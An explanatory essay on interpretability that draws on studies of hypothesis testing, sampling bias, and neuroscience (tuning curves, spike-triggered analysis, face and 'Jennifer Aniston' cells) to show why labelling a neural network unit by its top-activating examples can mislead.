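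The two kinds of error may not matter equally, though. A personnel director who worries mainly about hiring incompetent people should check on the people already hired. A doctor dealing with a dangerous infectious disease should worry more about missed cases, and examine people who tested negative even if few of them turn out to be ill. The same trade-off applies to labels. If a unit serves as an alarm for harmful requests, the harmful requests it misses could matter more than a few false alarms.

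### When the aim is to find the true rule

Klayman and Ha considered a person testing one hypothesis. Navarro and Perfors (2011), in *Hypothesis generation, sparse categories, and the positive test strategy*, ask instead how a person could identify the true rule among many as quickly as possible. They start with N equally plausible rules and assume that each answer eliminates every rule that predicted the opposite. If n rules predict "yes" to a question, the expected uncertainty left after the answer is

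(n log n + (N − n) log (N − n)) / N

The expected remaining uncertainty is smallest when half of the rules predict "yes" (n = N/2). With 32 rules and logarithms to base 2, the uncertainty starts at 5 bits, and a question that splits the rules evenly reduces it to 4. If only one rule predicts "yes", the expected uncertainty is still 4.80 bits, because the answer will almost certainly be "no" and eliminate only that rule.

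An ideal learner would therefore have no preference for positive tests and would always try to split the remaining rules in half. To explain why people don't do this, Navarro and Perfors assume that rules are sparse, meaning that on average each covers fewer than half of all possible cases, and that people can keep only a few rules in mind. When rules are sparse, a case chosen at random will usually fit fewer than half of them. Choosing a case that fits a rule you have in mind adds at least one to the number that fit and moves the split closer to even. In the example with 32 rules, going from one matching rule to two lowers the expected uncertainty from 4.80 to 4.66 bits.

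Sparse rules are common, but Navarro and Perfors point out that they aren't logically necessary. Every category has a complement, so for each small category like "dogs" there is a large one like "everything except dogs". They suggest that people prefer small categories because members of a good category resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. A small category's average similarity depends on fewer pairs, so it varies more by chance, and both the best and the worst categories tend to be small. They checked this using people's ratings of the similarity between 15 kinship terms, which can form 32,768 categories. The categories whose members resembled each other more than they resembled outsiders contained about half the terms on average, but those with the largest difference were mostly small.

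This gives a reason for people's hypotheses to be sparse, but the things they study, such as a neural network's units, might not divide up the world in the same way. The assumption about memory can also fail. A learner who can list all the remaining rules should go back to tests that split them in half, and a language model used as an explainer could write out 30 candidate labels and look for inputs on which they disagree. The assumption that the rules in mind are a roughly random sample of the plausible ones is also doubtful in Wason's task. A student whose ideas all involve equal spacing will choose equally spaced sets, and a "yes" then eliminates none of those ideas.

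Most importantly for labelling, Navarro and Perfors analyse only learners who choose their own questions, whereas an explainer usually receives examples that someone else has selected. Oaksford and Chater's 1994 analysis of the four-card problem, which Navarro and Perfors cite as another defence of positive tests, also relies on sparsity. Neither result shows that a set of active inputs, selected before the explainer has any hypothesis, is the best evidence for choosing between labels.

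### Judging whether two things go together

People also give positive cases extra weight when they have all the data. In a task that Ward and Jenkins introduced in 1965, participants saw a series of days on which someone had or hadn't seeded the clouds and it had or hadn't rained, and judged whether seeding affected rain. Each day falls into one of four groups. Suppose the counts are these:

| | Rain | No rain |
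|---|---|---|
| Seeding | 40 | 20 |
| No seeding | 20 | 10 |

The largest group is days with both seeding and rain, which makes seeding look effective. But it rained on 67% of the days with seeding and on 67% of the days without, so seeding made no difference. If there had been 180 days with neither seeding nor rain instead of 10, it would have rained on only 10% of the days without seeding. Seeding and rain would then be strongly related, even though the number of days with both would still be 40.

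Klayman and Ha reviewed studies of such tasks and report that people's judgments depend most on days with both events and least on days with neither. They explain this by positive testing. A person may think of days with seeding and ask whether it rained, or think of rainy days and ask whether there was seeding. Either way, the person counts the days with both events but not the days with neither. In 1985, Doherty and Falgout let people save some of the days to a computer's memory, and 32 of the 40 saving patterns they observed left out the days with neither event. People judge better when they see a summary of the counts instead of one day at a time, so memory is probably part of the problem.

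Ignoring cases where neither event occurs is more defensible when both events are rare. Among the million passages in the earlier table, 950 both fit the label and activate the unit. Only 20 would be expected to do both if the label and activation were unrelated, so each such passage is 47.5 times as likely if the association is real. There are 979,950 passages with neither, compared with an expected 979,020, so each of these is only about 1.001 times as likely if the association is real. Roughly 4,000 of them would provide as much evidence of an association as a single passage with both.

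A label can be associated with a unit without being correct. Klayman and Ha note that people in these tasks compare a hypothesis with a standard of "better than nothing", whereas in the 2-4-6 task they have to find the right rule. The difference matters for the 19,050 passages that fit the label but don't activate the unit. There would be 19,980 of them if the label and unit were unrelated, so each one is only slight evidence against an association. But each is also a counterexample to the claim that the label describes what activates the unit. A person can therefore correctly infer from joint presence alone that a unit has something to do with volcanoes, and still be badly wrong about which texts about volcanoes activate it.

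### Allowing for how a sample was drawn

A selected sample would do less damage if people allowed for the selection. Whether they do depends on what the selection removed.

Fiedler, Brinkmann and colleagues (1999), in *A Sampling Approach to Biases in Conditional Probability Judgments*, studied people who had to use samples of cases to estimate the probability of one event given another. The same difficulty arose when pooling 1,000 active passages with 1,000 silent ones made a sensitivity of just under 5% look like 98%. Choosing passages because they fit the label would give about the right answer.

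People in the experiments were quite accurate when they sampled by the event they were predicting from (in the example, whether the label fits). When they sampled by the outcome, rare outcomes were heavily over-represented and people's estimates were biased. Fiedler and colleagues found that the estimates generally matched the samples well, but people did not understand how their way of sampling had limited what they could infer from the sample. In *Beware of samples! A cognitive-ecological sampling approach to judgment biases* (2000), Fiedler extends this explanation to many errors of judgment. He argues that people process the sample in front of them reasonably well but cannot understand and correct for how it came about.

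Economists have studied a similar failure, which they call selection neglect. In an experiment in Enke's *What You See Is All There Is*, participants make a first guess at a number. A computer then openly shows them the signals that agree with their guess but not all of those that contradict it, and they estimate the number again. Anyone who treats the visible signals as the complete set will give an estimate too close to their first guess. According to López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas, in *Some Conditions (Not) Affecting Selection Neglect*, recent work suggests that people often fail to account for selection, and their own tightly controlled laboratory study found evidence of this in individual participants.

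But *Selective sampling and inductive inference* (Hayes, Banner and colleagues, 2019) found that people make some corrections for how examples were selected. The researchers showed 100 students pictures of 20 small birds from an island, all with an invented property called "plaxium blood". Half the students learned that scientists had only had time to sample small birds. The rest learned that the scientists had sampled only animals that tested positive for plaxium, which is the same kind of selection as collecting a unit's active inputs. All the students then estimated how many other animals, from sparrows to lizards, would have plaxium blood.

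Students in the plaxium-only group expected fewer of the other animals to have plaxium blood than students who thought only small birds had been eligible. This is sensible, because a search for animals with plaxium should have found some owls if owls had it, while a search restricted to small birds could not have found any. Telling students about five other animals without plaxium clearly lowered the small-birds group's estimates. It made much less difference to the plaxium-only group, who had already drawn a similar conclusion from the absence of other animals.

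In a second experiment, 225 people learned about small rocks containing plaxium. The reason the rocks were selected made no clear difference after 2 rocks but made a large difference after 6 or 12. This is as it should be, because a sample of two could easily contain no large rocks by chance.

The same reasoning can narrow a unit's label without any silent inputs. Suppose a quarter of the volcano texts in a collection describe eruptions. If a unit responded to all the volcano texts, the chance that four randomly drawn active volcano texts would all describe eruptions is (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256. If it responded only to eruptions, the chance would be 1. Four such texts don't contradict "volcanoes", but they favor "erupting volcanoes" by 256 to 1. Hayes and colleagues build on this idea, known as the size principle. A broader hypothesis covers more possible cases, so each observed case is less probable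 under it.

The inference requires a random sample of the texts that activate the unit, but top examples are chosen because they activate it most strongly. A unit that responds to all texts about volcanoes, but most strongly to those about eruptions, would have the same four top examples as a unit that responds only to eruptions. The inference also requires knowing how common eruptions are among texts about volcanoes, which can't be learned from the active texts alone. If nearly all texts about volcanoes described eruptions, four active texts about eruptions would be very weak evidence that the unit responds only to eruptions.

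People don't always take such frequencies into account. In Hayes and colleagues' third experiment, 789 participants learned whether large rocks were common or rare. The absence of large rocks should count for less when they are rare, but the plaxium-only group showed no clear sign of this adjustment, in this experiment or in three similar ones. The adjustment appeared in a fourth experiment, which made the frequency ratio about 25 to 1 instead of 6 to 1 and showed it as two side-by-side columns of rocks.

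People still made one error even when they handled the selection well. A search for plaxium would leave out any small birds without it, so 20 small birds with plaxium blood don't show that small birds in general have it. The statistical model that Hayes and colleagues fitted to the results allowed for this and gave lower estimates for small birds than the students did. The students had noticed that owls and lizards were missing from the sample, but they seemed less likely to consider that some small birds might be missing too. Text about a dormant volcano is missing from a unit's active inputs in the same way.

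## Preferred stimuli and tuning curves in neuroscience

Neuroscientists faced the labelling problem long before anyone trained a large neural network. They have named cells after the stimulus that excites them most, such as a vertical edge, a face or, in one famous case, the actress Jennifer Aniston. They have also developed ways to measure how a cell responds to other stimuli, but still disagree about how much those responses matter.

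### Two ways to describe a cell

A brain cell signals with spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. Its tuning curve is its average response as a function of some property of the stimulus:

f(θ) = average number of spikes, given a stimulus with property θ

For a cell in the visual cortex, θ might be the angle of a line. An experimenter measures the curve by showing lines at a range of angles, many times each, and averaging the spike counts for each angle. The angle at the top of the curve is the cell's preferred stimulus. *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding* (Butts and Goldman, 2006) reports that people most often interpret tuning curves by treating the stimulus at the peak as the most important one for the cell.

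An experimenter can also start from the spikes and collect the stimuli that came just before each one. This gives the distribution of stimuli given a response. A unit's top examples are an extreme version of it, limited to the strongest responses. This distribution can disagree with the tuning curve, which gives the average response to each stimulus. Suppose a cell fires 20 spikes on average to a vertical line and 10 to a horizontal one, and the experimenter shows 20 vertical and 80 horizontal lines. The vertical lines produce about 400 spikes and the horizontal lines about 800, so two thirds of the spikes follow a horizontal line even though the cell responds twice as strongly to vertical ones.

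The remedy is to divide by how often each stimulus appeared. Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues, in *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, write this as

P(spike | stimulus) ∝ P(stimulus | spike) / P(stimulus)

In the example, vertical lines get (1/3)/0.2 = 1.67 and horizontal lines get (2/3)/0.8 = 0.83, which restores the ratio of two to one. This calculation uses the same Bayes' rule that connects the match rate to the sensitivity. The denominator counts every stimulus, including those that produced no spikes.

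### The spike-triggered average

Tuning curves work well for one or two properties, but most stimuli have many more. Chichilnisky (2001), in *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses*, gives the example of a display with 256 pixels, three colours and 15 time steps, which takes 11,520 numbers to describe. Experimenters can't test every combination, so they show the cell a random flicker and average the stretches that came before its spikes to get the spike-triggered average.

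Chichilnisky worked out when this average reveals what the cell computes. The model is close to the simple artificial neuron described earlier:

average response to s = N(w · s)

Here s is the list of numbers describing the stimulus, w is a list of weights, and N is a curve that turns the weighted sum into a firing rate. N can have a threshold or level off at high values. The aim is to recover w.

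Suppose the flicker is symmetric, meaning that any two stimuli with the same overall contrast are equally likely. Every stimulus then has an equally likely mirror image across the line through w. The two have the same weighted sum, so they produce the same average response. Adding them cancels the parts perpendicular to w and leaves a sum along w. This holds for every pair, so the spike-triggered average is proportional to w, provided that the cell's responses shift the average at all.

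An average of the stimuli before spikes, like a match rate, means little without a baseline. Schwartz and colleagues therefore define the spike-triggered average as the mean of the stimuli before spikes minus the mean of all the stimuli shown. With random flicker, the experimenter knows the second mean from the design. Selecting moments by their spikes doesn't distort the estimate of w, because the design supplies the information that the average stimulus at moments without spikes would have provided.

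Features often occur together in natural images and ordinary text, which can make it hard to tell which one a cell or unit responds to. If two neighbouring pixels always have the same brightness and only one of them affects the cell, both will appear in the average of the images that activate it. Texts that mention volcanoes also tend to mention lava, so even a fair sample of the texts that activate a unit can't always show which word matters.

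Estimating the curve N also requires the time bins in which the cell did not spike. Chichilnisky groups short time bins by the weighted sum of the stimulus and averages the spike counts in each group, including bins with no spikes. Without those bins, the estimate would measure how strongly the cell fires when it fires, but not how often a given stimulus fails to excite it.

### Finding stimuli that suppress a cell

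The spike-triggered average fails for some common cells, such as complex cells in the visual cortex. These respond equally to a pattern and its photographic negative, so the two cancel and the average is flat. Comparing the spread of the stimuli that precede spikes with the spread of all stimuli shown can still reveal what affects the cell.

Suppose an experimenter shows a bar that is dark (−1), invisible (0) or bright (+1), each a third of the time.

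| Cell | Bars that came before spikes | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the bar | −1, 0, +1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Fires to any visible bar | −1, +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Goes silent at any visible bar | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three cells have the same average. The stimulus variance before spikes is higher than the variance across all stimuli (0.67) when a visible bar excites the cell, and lower when the bar suppresses it.

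Spike-triggered covariance extends this to many dimensions. Writing sₙ for the stimulus before spike n, A for their average and N for the number of spikes, Schwartz and colleagues compute the matrix

C = Σ (sₙ − A)(sₙ − A)ᵀ / (N − 1)

The variance along any unit vector u is then uᵀCu. Standard algebra finds the directions of largest and smallest variance. A direction with unusually low variance is suppressive, because stimuli far along it either way rarely come before a spike.

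Schwartz and colleagues tried this on a simulated cell with one pattern that excited it and two that suppressed it. They used 250,000 random stimuli, each made of 48 numbers, and the cell fired 30,444 spikes. Two directions had much lower variance than the rest, and together they approximately recovered the two suppressive patterns. To rule out chance, they recommend breaking any real connection between spikes and stimuli by randomly shifting the spikes in time, repeating this 1,000 times, and checking how extreme the variances become. The error in a recovered direction shrinks with the square root of the number of spikes, so halving the error takes four times as many spikes. Researchers have used the method to find suppressive patterns in real cells in salamander and monkey retinas and in the monkey visual cortex.

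Suppression can be inferred here from the stimuli that are missing before spikes. A list of top examples can't support the same inference without a record of what else was in the dataset. Even the full comparison identifies only the set of directions that affect the cell, and the individual patterns it returns may be mixtures of the ones the cell uses.

### Which cells get recorded

For decades, experimenters also selected which cells to study by how they responded. In the 1950s and 1960s, according to the Allen Institute, a brain research organisation in Seattle, researchers moved a single electrode through the brain until they found a cell that responded reliably, then looked for the stimulus that made it respond most strongly. They were unlikely to study cells that hardly ever fired.

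Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated in 2005 that this bias might have hidden as much as 60% of the cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process most signals from the eyes. Olshausen explains the reasoning in a section of *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*, by Carandini, Demb and colleagues. Studies of the brain's energy use implied an average firing rate of about one spike per second, but many published recordings had background rates well above that. Less selective recording methods had also found many more quiet cells in other areas.

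Olshausen and Field concluded that science had yet to account for as much as 85% of what V1 does. If researchers have characterised 40% of the cells, and their models explain 30% to 40% of the variation in those cells' responses to natural scenes, they have explained about 12% to 16% of the whole. This estimate is rough because it counts the unrecorded cells as unexplained. Those cells might behave much like the recorded ones, but researchers could not check this by studying only cells that were easy to find.

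In a later and much larger survey, Allen Institute researchers analysed nearly 60,000 cells in the visual cortex of mice watching images and film clips. A report on the work was headlined *Nine Out of Ten Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way We Thought*. The headline refers to how well the textbook account fits the cells, and doesn't imply that nine in ten have no preferred stimulus.

### Cells that seem unresponsive

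A recorded cell can also be left out of the analysis because its average firing shows no response. Insanally, Carcea and colleagues (2019), in *Spike-timing-dependent ensemble encoding by non-classically responsive cortical neurons*, looked for information in such cells. They trained 15 rats to poke their noses into a port for food after a 4 kHz tone and to ignore six other tones between 0.5 and 32 kHz. The rats responded to 88% of target tones and 7% of the others. The researchers recorded 103 cells in the auditory cortex and 74 in a frontal area. By their statistical tests, 107 of the 177 cells (60%) neither changed their firing after a tone nor gradually changed it over the trial.

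The researchers then examined the gaps between spikes. For each cell they collected the gaps from a set of training trials, separately for target and non-target tones, and estimated how likely each length of gap was in each case. On a new trial they started at even odds and updated them with every gap:

new odds of target = old odds × P(gap | target) / P(gap | non-target)

In one cell, gaps of 50 to 100 milliseconds between spikes suggested the target, while shorter and longer gaps suggested another tone. A cell could fire at the same average rate in both conditions and still help distinguish them. One example trial ended with a 61% probability of the target, so the evidence from a single cell on a single trial could be weak.

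Insanally and colleagues found significant information about tones and decisions in cells of both kinds. In the frontal area, groups of apparently unresponsive cells represented the type of tone more accurately than the auditory cortex did. Their spike timings had a consistent meaning across the group on correct trials but not on error trials. This difference between correct and error trials makes it more plausible that the rat's brain uses the information, but decoding can't prove that it does. A later study, *Dynamic gating of perceptual flexibility by non-classically responsive cortical neurons*, reported that learning preferentially recruited such cells in the auditory cortex of mice.

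In this study, "unresponsive" meant unresponsive to seven tones in one task, on one measure. Insanally and colleagues point out that other sounds or tasks might activate the same cells. Similarly, an artificial unit that appears dead might activate on other inputs, although it outputs only one number per input and so has no spike timing to analyze.

### The "Jennifer Aniston" cells

The best-known preferred stimuli in neuroscience come from the human medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. In 2005 Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported that some cells there responded to different pictures of the same person or place, and that some of these also responded to the person's name. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes a cell that fired to three pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, and another that did the same for Saddam Hussein.

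Journalists connected these findings with the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical cell that represents only one thing. *The Value of Failure in Science* recounts that Quian Quiroga did not accept that interpretation, at least in its original form. The Oprah Winfrey cell also fired, less strongly, to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. But the disagreement depends more on how the cells would respond to pictures that researchers did not show.

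*Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* reports that cells in this region respond to only 1% to 3% of the pictures in an experiment. A cell this selective may still respond to many of the thousands of people, places and things a person knows. Waydo and colleagues (2006) estimated that a typical cell responds to about half a percent of them, which would be 50 to 150 things for an adult who recognises between 10,000 and 30,000.

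A cell that responds to many things can look like a grandmother cell, which responds to only one. Suppose a cell responds to 50 of the 10,000 things a patient knows, and researchers show the patient pictures of 100 of the 10,000, chosen at random. There is a 39% chance that the cell responds to at least one picture. If it does, there is a 77% chance that it responds to exactly one. Most such cells that responded at all would therefore seem to represent a single thing. A label such as "Jennifer Aniston" would be correct but would leave out the other 49 things the cell responds to.

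Some neurons do respond selectively to particular people or places. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* describes a cell that averaged only 0.5 spikes per second but fired 45% of all its spikes in response to a picture of Stonehenge, one of 12 pictures shown. The cell clearly responded selectively to Stonehenge, even though more than half of its spikes came at other times. Researchers could also use such cells to work out which person a patient was looking at, though usually not which picture of that person. So a label naming a person can describe something the cells reliably represent, even if it would be wrong to say that they respond only to that person.

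### The peak or the slope of the curve

Even in a complete tuning curve, the peak may not be the most informative part. The curve is flat there, so a small change in the stimulus barely changes the response, while the same change on the slope has a large effect. Butts and Goldman found that either part can be more informative, depending on how variable the cell's responses are.

A cell that responds to the direction of movement might fire 100 spikes per second on average at 0°, with its rate falling off as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30°. Butts and Goldman simulated a curve of this shape with random noise that grew with the firing rate. The table uses their low noise level and one four times as high. It gives the difference between the average responses to two directions, divided by the average of the standard deviations of those responses. A higher number means that a single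 response is better evidence of which of the two directions was shown.

| Directions compared | Average rates | Separation, low noise | Separation, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° and 6° | 100 and 98 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 27° and 33° | 67 and 55 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 0° and 180° | 100 and 0 | 27 | 6.8 |
| 30° and 180° | 61 and 0 | 19 | 4.8 |

With low noise, the cell distinguishes 27° from 33° well but can hardly distinguish 0° from 6°. With high noise, neighbouring directions are hard to tell apart anywhere on the curve, but the cell can still distinguish movement in roughly its preferred direction from movement in the opposite direction, and does this best at the peak.

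Butts and Goldman combined both abilities in one measure. It starts from entropy, H, which expresses uncertainty about the stimulus in bits. Eight equally likely directions have an entropy of 3 bits. A response that narrows them to two equally likely ones leaves 1 bit, so it provides 2 bits of information. For a response r and a stimulus θ,

information from r = H(stimulus) − H(stimulus | r)

information for θ = Σ P(r | θ) × information from r

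The second line averages over all the responses that θ can produce. When noise was low in the simulation, the best-encoded directions were 37° to either side of the peak, near the steepest part of the curve. With four times the noise, the best-encoded direction was at the peak.

Real cells differed in whether they were most informative at the peak of the tuning curve or near its slopes. A V1 cell with an average firing rate was most informative at its peak. One firing three times as fast, with relatively less variable responses, was most informative near the slopes, though almost as informative at the peak. A wind-sensing cell in the cricket was most informative 67° away from its peak at the noise level measured in experiments, and at its peak when Butts and Goldman tripled the noise. When they calculated how much information the cell added to three others, it was most informative at its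 peak only once the noise reached five times the measured level, because the group averaged out some of the noise.

Whether the slope or the peak of a tuning curve is more informative also depends on the task. The slope is better for telling apart two directions 6° apart, at every noise level that Butts and Goldman tried, while the peak is better for telling apart opposite directions. Finding out roughly what a unit detects is like the second task, so top examples suit it. Someone who wants to know what changes the unit's activation from 4 to 5 learns little from inputs that all activate it near its maximum.

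Butts and Goldman count as variability both random noise in the response and the effects of any stimulus property that the parameter θ leaves out. Artificial units usually have only the second kind, since the same input gives the same activation every time. For example, two texts about eruptions can activate a unit very differently because of their grammar or length, and relative to the label "eruptions" that difference acts as noise.

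### What the other stimuli show

A cell's strong preference for one category can hide how it responds to other stimuli. Face cells in the monkey brain respond more to faces than to other objects, so researchers have mostly studied them with faces. Vinken and colleagues (2023) recorded cells in and around the brain's face-selective patches while monkeys looked at hundreds of objects. The cells gave graded responses to objects that weren't faces, and those responses predicted how strongly each cell preferred faces. Vinken and colleagues took this as a reason to describe each cell by a direction in a general space of objects instead of concentrating on its most effective stimulus.

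*Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026) complicates that conclusion. The researchers also showed monkeys a large set of faces and other objects, and described each image by its values in a late layer of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. For each face cell, they found the direction in this space along which its response increased, once using only faces and once using only other objects. The two directions were uncorrelated, though they should have agreed if the cell used one general direction. The directions from objects all pointed towards faces, which would help to detect a face, while the directions from faces varied more and would help to tell faces apart. The cells' responses to faces followed the object direction at first, then switched to the face direction about 100 milliseconds after the image appeared.

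A researcher would therefore have needed non-face objects to learn how the cells detect faces, and a range of faces to learn how they distinguish one face from another. The results show that adding inputs from outside the preferred category can't replace careful sampling within it.

Some cells also have a distinct kind of stimulus that suppresses them. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) recorded 453 cells in V1 and 394 in V4, a middle stage of visual processing where cells respond to things like curves, textures and colours. The recordings in each area came from two monkeys, which saw between 7,500 and 15,000 different images in a session. To test more images than a monkey could view, the researchers trained a "digital twin" of each cell, a neural network that predicts the cell's response to any image.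 They kept the twins whose predictions correlated above 0.4 with the cell's average responses to new images, which left 443 cells in V1 and 205 in V4. They then ran 1.2 million images through these twins and examined the images with the highest and lowest predicted responses for each cell.

Many cells fired steadily even when the screen was grey, so their rates could fall as well as rise. The images that activated such a cell least also had features in common. In V1 they often differed from the most activating images in the angle, spacing or texture of their lines, and in V4 they might share a different curve or combination of colours. According to a model of how similar images look to people, the least activating images were about as similar to one another as the most activating ones were. For all 168 V4 cells whose responses weren't sparse, the similarity was greater than chance would explain.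 Three visual areas of the mouse showed the same general pattern.

Karantzas and colleagues then tested whether an image's similarity to the top and bottom images could predict the V4 cells' modelled responses to about 200,000 other images. For cells without sparse responses, the two similarities explained 23% of the variation on average, compared with 4% when random images replaced both sets. Replacing either set alone also made the predictions worse. A description based only on the preferred images would therefore miss part of what regularly affected these cells.

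Most of these results depend on the digital twins. As a check, the researchers selected, from the images the monkeys had seen, the one each twin predicted would produce the weakest response. In cells without sparse responses, that image did tend to push the firing rate below baseline. Separately trained models also gave consistent predictions about which images were suppressive. But while earlier studies confirmed in living animals that images designed to excite a cell do so, experimenters have rarely tested images designed to suppress one. The researchers matched the images for overall contrast, but this doesn't completely rule out contrast as a cause of some of the suppression.

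Suppression below a baseline is different from silence. Its closest counterpart in an artificial network is the negative activation of a gated neuron.

### The case for preferred stimuli

Sometimes the preferred stimulus is nearly enough to describe how a cell responds. In Chichilnisky's model, the average response depends only on the weighted sum w · s. Among stimuli of equal contrast, this sum is highest for the one shaped exactly like w, so if N rises steadily, the cell responds most to that stimulus. Someone who knows this stimulus and the curve N can predict the average response to every other stimulus, including those that leave the cell silent.

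Chichilnisky found that this works well for cells that carry signals from the eye to the brain. He estimated w and N from one stretch of random flicker, then predicted responses to a different stretch, which the cell saw many times. For one monkey cell, the model's typical error in predicting the response to the tenth showing was 0.384 spikes per 15-millisecond bin. Averaging the cell's responses to the previous nine showings was only slightly better, with an error of 0.382. For a second cell, the model's error was 0.499, and the lowest error from averaging repeats was 0.465. Predictions were generally close to this limit across 25 monkey cells and 12 salamander cells.

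This is much stronger evidence than a set of images that look alike, because the model also had to predict the weak responses correctly. Its predictions also depended on N, which Chichilnisky estimated using silent moments as well as active ones. However, the test used the same kind of flicker that was used to build the model. Carandini and colleagues warn that such a model's predictions would quickly get worse if almost any aspect of the stimulus changed, such as its contrast.

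The simple picture also works less well deeper in the visual system. In 2005, the best conventional models predicted about 40% of the explainable variation in V1 cells' responses to natural scenes, and a preliminary model for V4 predicted only about 10%. Those models already allowed for more than one preferred pattern. But one V1 study that Carandini and colleagues review found that what excited a cell stayed much the same whether the images were artificial or natural, while what inhibited it changed in complex ways. If this is generally true, a label based on what excites a cell would be incomplete, but it would apply to new stimuli better than a description of what inhibits the cell.

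Defenders of preferred stimuli can also appeal to sparse coding, the idea that the brain represents each scene with a few strongly active cells out of many. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) describes how responding sparsely to natural images can account for the patterns that excite V1's simple cells. In a sparse code, a strong response is informative because it is rare, while a cell's inactivity on any one image carries little information because nearly all the other cells are inactive too.

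Recordings from mice give this idea some support. IRCN (2020), a neuroscience research centre in Tokyo, reports an experiment that reconstructed natural images from activity in the visual cortex. A surprisingly small number of highly active cells was enough to reconstruct a single image, and adding other cells made the reconstruction worse. This suggests that the strongest responses carry most of the usable information about an image, at least with this reconstruction method.

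However, reconstructing an image from its most active cells is different from labelling a cell by its most activating images. Karantzas and colleagues note that a population can be sparse even if each cell responds to many things, as long as different cells are active at different times. The mouse experiment is therefore better evidence for ignoring weakly active cells when reconstructing an image than for ignoring a cell's weak responses when labelling it.

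The most direct support for looking only at the strongest responses comes from the sparse cells that Karantzas and colleagues studied, which stayed near baseline for most images and fired strongly to a few. For these cells, only similarity to the most activating images had predictive value, and replacing the least activating images with random ones made almost no difference. The twins couldn't reliably identify a weakest image because the weak responses were nearly all alike, so there was little point in looking for a theme among the lowest-ranked images.

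Only 37 of the 205 V4 cells were sparse in this sense, though no natural gap separated them from the rest and the researchers chose the cut-off for convenience. Sparse autoencoder features, which are at zero on nearly every input, are more like these 37 cells, while gated neurons, which have negative activations, are more like the other 168. Sparseness makes it safe to ignore the bottom of the ranking only when looking for themes. It doesn't guarantee that a label covers everything at the top. A cell that responds to 50 of 10,000 things is very sparse, but a label that names one of them still leaves out the other 49.

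## Weak activations below the top examples

Unlike the sparse cells in the monkey study, many artificial units have many activations between zero and their maximum. The invented volcano unit responds more weakly to a lava cake recipe, a geyser and a cracked boiler than to eruptions. Researchers disagree about whether a label should cover inputs like these. They also use "weak" in three senses, which makes some of their results look more contradictory than they are.

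### What counts as weak

An activation can be low for that unit, compared with its activations on other inputs. It can be low for that token, compared with the activations of other units. Or it can have little effect on the model's output. The size of a unit's contribution to later layers is its activation times the length of its fixed vector. Suppose three units respond to the same token:

| Unit | Activation | Its highest activation on any input | Share of its highest | Length of its vector | Size of its contribution |
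|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 10 | 30% | 1 | 3.0 |
| B | 1.9 | 2 | 95% | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| C | 1.0 | 4 | 25% | 4 | 4.0 |

Unit A has the highest activation on this token, unit B is close to the top of its own range, and unit C contributes the most. C's top examples would not include this token, and a researcher who kept only the most active unit would delete C.

Even a large contribution may have little effect on the output. Later layers may be insensitive to the vector's direction, or the unit may promote a word the model was already almost certain to output. Measuring the effect requires an experiment, usually an ablation, in which a researcher sets the activation to zero and checks how the output changes.

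"Low for that unit" is also ambiguous, because it can mean low by rank or low relative to the unit's maximum. If a unit's highest activation is 10 but it exceeds 1 on only 1% of inputs, an activation of 1.5 is in the top 1% by rank but at only 15% of the maximum. Any count of how many things a neuron responds to depends on which measure researchers use. Cammarata suspects that they mostly use percentiles because percentiles are easier to think about. Cammarata would rather respect each neuron's natural range than impose one standard on all of them.

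### Labels for the whole range

Early automated labelling of image models used a very high cut-off. Network Dissection, an influential method, starts with images in which people have outlined objects and other concepts. It finds the places where a neuron's activation is in its top 0.5% and picks the concept whose outlines overlap most with them. The measure of overlap is

intersection over union = area with both the concept and a high activation / area with at least one of them

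La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) objected in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that this cut-off is arbitrary. A network that looks uninterpretable above it might be interpretable at lower activations, or the reverse. Their method sorts a neuron's non-zero activations into bands (five in one illustration) and searches for the label that best overlaps with each band. Labels can combine concepts with "and", "or" and "and not". For the volcano unit, the method might return "eruption" for activations above 7, "lava cake" for those around 4 and "escaping steam" for those below 3.

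Moving the cut-off changed which categories of concept appeared in the labels. La Rosa and colleagues also describe "progressive specialisation", where labels become more specific as the activation rises, and "unspecialised" activations, which don't correspond to any particular concept. For some neurons, the concepts in different activation bands had no obvious connection to each other. La Rosa (2024), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, gives the example of a neuron that responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different bands.

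A search for the best label will return one even for a band of noise, so finding a label for weak activations is not enough to show that the label is meaningful. La Rosa and colleagues warn that a longer formula can raise the overlap artificially, and they recommend reporting several measures together, including "activation coverage" and "detection accuracy". Activation coverage is the match rate within a band. Detection accuracy is the share of the concept's area where the activation falls within the band, which is the sensitivity for that band alone.

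Separate labels for weak bands are of little use if those activations hardly affect the network. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how the model's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. Loss is a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. A neuron's impact on an image is the average of how much it raises accuracy and how much it lowers loss, each as a fraction of the model's total. Ranking the images by the neuron's activation then gives

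share of impact from the top images = Σ |impact| over the top images / Σ |impact| over all images

If every image mattered equally, the top 10% of images would account for 10% of the impact. The actual averages were:

| Images with the highest activations | First layer | Last group of layers | All neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
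| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

Each of the top 100 images has about 7.6 times the average impact, so strong activations matter more individually. But 98.5% of the impact comes from the other images because there are so many more of them. In the first layer, even the top half of the images accounts for little more than half the impact.

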